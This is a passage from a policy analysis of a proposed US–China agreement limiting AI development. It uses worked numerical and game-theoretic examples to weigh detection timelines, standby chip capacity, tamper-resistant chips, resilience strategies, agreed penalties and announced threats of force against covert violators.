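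| Terms | T | m | Latest useful discovery | Actual discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 24 | 10 | Month 14 | Month 18 | Four months late |
| Better monitoring only | 24 | 10 | Month 14 | Month 16 | Two months late |
| Standby capacity only | 24 | 7 | Month 17 | Month 18 | One month late |
| Both | 24 | 7 | Month 17 | Month 16 | One month to spare |
| Both, but the violator secretly uses its own standby capacity | 21 | 7 | Month 14 | Month 16 | Two months late |

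Neither improvement is enough alone, but together they make matching possible again. But standby capacity could save the violator three months too, as in the last row. T and m would then fall by the same amount, and the injured state would be no better off than with better monitoring alone.

Standby capacity therefore helps an honest state only if a cheater cannot use it in secret. The two sides could keep the chips switched off under seals and cameras, since inspectors can confirm that a chip is idle much more easily than they can tell what a working chip is doing. But the violator could break the seals openly once its rival had discovered the program. If the extra chips reduced its remaining work from eight months to five, the injured state, needing seven, would again be two months late. To prevent this, each side might store its reserve in a third country that would release it only to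 the victim of a proven breach. The host would then have to decide who had cheated, probably under heavy pressure from both sides.

A low limit lengthens the violator's program, but it also lengthens the injured state's effort to match it, because the injured state has obeyed the limit too. If the limit adds six months to both T and m, the injured state must still discover the cheating by month 14 to match in time. Secrecy probably slows the violator, though, so the limit might add six months to its program and only three to an open one. That would move the deadline to month 17. Even if a low limit does nothing for matching, it leaves more time to inspect, negotiate or arrange a halt.

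Scher and colleagues considered having states dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, the opposite of keeping standby capacity. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided to let states keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, though they admit this makes a quick breakout easier.

### How much the first cheater gains

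Aarne and Petrie ask what kind of agreement would give the first state to break it the smallest advantage. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth U. Cheating starts a race, which ends in catastrophe for both with probability d. Otherwise the first cheater wins with probability w, and losing is worth nothing. A state keeps the agreement if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

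If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state should cheat only if it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56 percent. If winning is worth 2 but the risk of catastrophe is a third, the threshold is about 75 percent.

The terms of an agreement mostly affect w, the violator's chance of winning. Suppose that chance is 90 percent with late detection and no standby capacity, and 60 percent under better terms. With U at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, cheating would be worth about 1.2 under the weaker terms and 0.8 under the better ones, so only the better terms would deter it.

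Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using their tamper-resistant chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips report how they have been used but do not stop anyone from breaking the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and a state cannot change the rules without the others' consent.

Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than rules built into the chips. If a state found a way to disable the built-in rules on its own chips, its rival's chips would still be restricted, perhaps for months. Under verification, the rival could switch its chips to the forbidden work as soon as it detected the cheating. The drawback is that both sides would have a lot of computing power ready to use, so the agreement's collapse would set off a very fast race.

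They make an exception for an advantage so decisive that a state could use it before anyone reacted. Built-in rules would then be better, because detection alone would come too late. In 2025 they judged this scenario implausible under nearly continuous monitoring, since the cheater would have to finish within hours. But that reasoning applies only if the forbidden work takes place on monitored chips. A program on hidden chips might run for 18 months, as in the earlier example.

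The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than human extinction. Aarne and Petrie recognize that most governments would consider extinction worse, which would make cheating more tempting than they estimate. The model leaves out preventive war too. A state that expected to be attacked for cheating would have another reason not to cheat, but a state that had been cheated and expected to lose the race would have a reason to attack.

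### Making the gain less useful

An agreement can also make the power shift smaller. If power grids, banks and armed forces can withstand what a violator's AI might do, the violator gains less from it. In the bargaining model, reducing the shift from 0.3 to 0.26 would make a settlement possible, so even a modest improvement in defenses could help. Resilience can also give the injured state more time. If the violator planned to use software flaws that the injured state had already repaired, and needed four more months to find others, then an injured state that discovered the program in month 18 would have ten months instead of six. Ten months is how long it needed to match the program without standby capacity.

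Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies on resilience and sets no limits on AI progress. The United States would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The strategy has a large practical advantage over an agreement because it doesn't depend on China's consent or on inspectors. It also cannot fail through secret cheating, since there would be no limits to violate.

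Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience is enough. They expect AI to help produce some weapons that are cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against, and they give biological weapons as a possible example. Attackers might have the advantage for a while even where defenders would eventually prevail. Their main worry is that someone will build AI that nobody can control, and a stronger power grid would offer little protection against that. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in which danger they treat as most important. A government has good reason to prefer AGI Rideout if it mainly fears domination by a rival, but it needs limits on AI if its main fear is the AI itself.

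A state could try to combine resilience with an agreement, but some kinds of resilience conflict with one. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that nobody can destroy it in a surprise attack. That would conflict with inspections that have to locate every large group of chips. Limits on AI may also weaken defenses, because the injured state might need a model about as good as the violator's to find the flaws that model could exploit, and the agreement forbids it to build one. Protecting submarines, adding spare transformers to the power grid and replacing old encryption cause neither problem.

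### What game models of the race imply

RAND researchers have used simple games to study when rivals would restrain themselves. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries each choose a cautious pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added danger. A cautious country facing an accelerating one still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

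(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. The left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than c, so both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. Standby capacity would raise x, the cautious country's chance of finishing first. Resilience and a promise to share the benefits would narrow the gap between winning and losing. Raising x to 0.35 or cutting the gap from 80 to 40 would each lower the left side to 12, which is still more than c. Doing both would lower it to 6, making restraint possible but not certain, because each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

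When rivals meet repeatedly, each can punish cheating later, which usually makes cooperation easier. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI is different because it arrives only once, and in their model the game then ends. Suppose the original numbers still apply, and that in each round before AGI arrives a country gets 2 if both are cautious, 1 if both accelerate, and 3 if it alone accelerates. A cheater gains from accelerating alone for one round, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the cheater gains 4.2 and loses 19. If the chance is 50 percent, it gains 13 and loses 11. The threat of future punishment therefore deters least when both countries think AGI is close.

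The calculation assumes the other country notices the cheating after one round. A covert program may stay ahead for many rounds, and Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect a breach.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In his basic game, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does. "Wonder weapons," repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes worsen the outcome. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether repetition helps, but in both models a shared fear of AI makes restraint easier. An agreement would probably last longer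 if both governments signed it because they feared AI than if one signed mainly to slow the other down.

### Consequences agreed beforehand

The injured state in the earlier example had three months to decide what to do, and governments could easily use up that time if they had to invent a procedure. According to CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Stokes's report, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The White House did not announce a regular dialogue until September.

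Officials may also choose badly under pressure. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the American government in an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive responses that bypassed the normal process. In another series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis began. That scenario involved cyberattacks by AI, not cheating on an agreement, but the need for a plan would be much the same.

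The draft agreement would require an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure, allows up to ten days for an explanation. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the consensus rule would let the United States or China veto its own punishment, so these measures would work mainly against other countries.

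Penalties that need no vote would avoid the veto. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, AI chips need a software update signed by all the approving states, and each update expires after about three months. If a state discovered a violation in month 18 and refused to sign the next update, all the chips in the system, including its own, would lose full use of their capacity by month 21. This would freeze all sides rather than punish the violator. A freeze may be what the injured state needs, though it would not affect hidden chips outside the system.

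An agreement could also release the injured state from its limits as soon as a breach was proven, so that it could start matching the violator. The draft instead requires a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large groups of chips during that year. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the others may still use force against it. This is consistent with Scher and colleagues' view that superintelligence would be catastrophic whoever built it, but it rules out matching from the start, which leaves force as the remaining remedy if a violator ignores sanctions.

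### Announcing force in advance

Under Article XII of the draft, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions." These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, and except in an emergency a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state does not need the Council's permission, so a violator cannot veto the attack, but the Council reviews it afterwards. The state must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government.

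The other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. That promise is worth little when the target is a nuclear power that has already broken the agreement. The attacker may also ignore the rules on when to stop. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a treaty right to act alone to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops are still there.

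Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as many do. They stated it because they think potential cheaters are more likely to be deterred if they know what will happen, and because a written rule can limit when and how states attack.

Mazarr thinks threats of this kind would do more harm than good. He doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks a state close to superintelligence might try to reach it before the attack came, since it could then prevent the attack. An announced threat could therefore make a violator hurry after discovery, when the injured state most needs time. Mazarr expects such threats to encourage secrecy too.

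In the earlier game of hidden arming, a state cheated unless it faced at least a 53 percent chance of attack. Suppose its rival would detect 70 percent of programs and, if it had made no public threat, would attack half of those it detected. The chance of attack would be 35 percent, so the state would cheat. If a public threat made the rival attack 80 percent of the programs it detected, the chance would rise to 56 percent, enough to deter cheating. But if the threat also led cheaters to hide their work better, so that the rival detected only 60 percent of programs, the chance would be 48 percent. The state would still cheat, and its program would be harder to find.

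An announcement makes a threat more believable partly because backing down becomes embarrassing. Suppose the injured state would lose 8 by acquiescing and 10 by attacking. Without an announcement, it would acquiesce. If breaking its word would add another 3 to its losses, acquiescing would mean losing 11, so it would attack and end up worse off than if it had never made the threat. The prospect of reputational damage helps to deter cheating, but it can also push a government into a war it does not want.

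A government can still back down. In August 2012 President Obama said using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line." A year later Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus, and Obama prepared to attack but did not. Critics thought backing down damaged American credibility, but the threat helped produce a deal in which Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. Syria had not declared everything, and it used sarin again in 2017.

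That deal suggests a narrower threat for an AI agreement. The parties could announce that a state caught cheating must halt within days and admit inspectors, and that they will use force only if it refuses. The violator could then avoid an attack by complying, and the injured state could keep its word without using force. The inspectors would still have to find every site where the work might continue.
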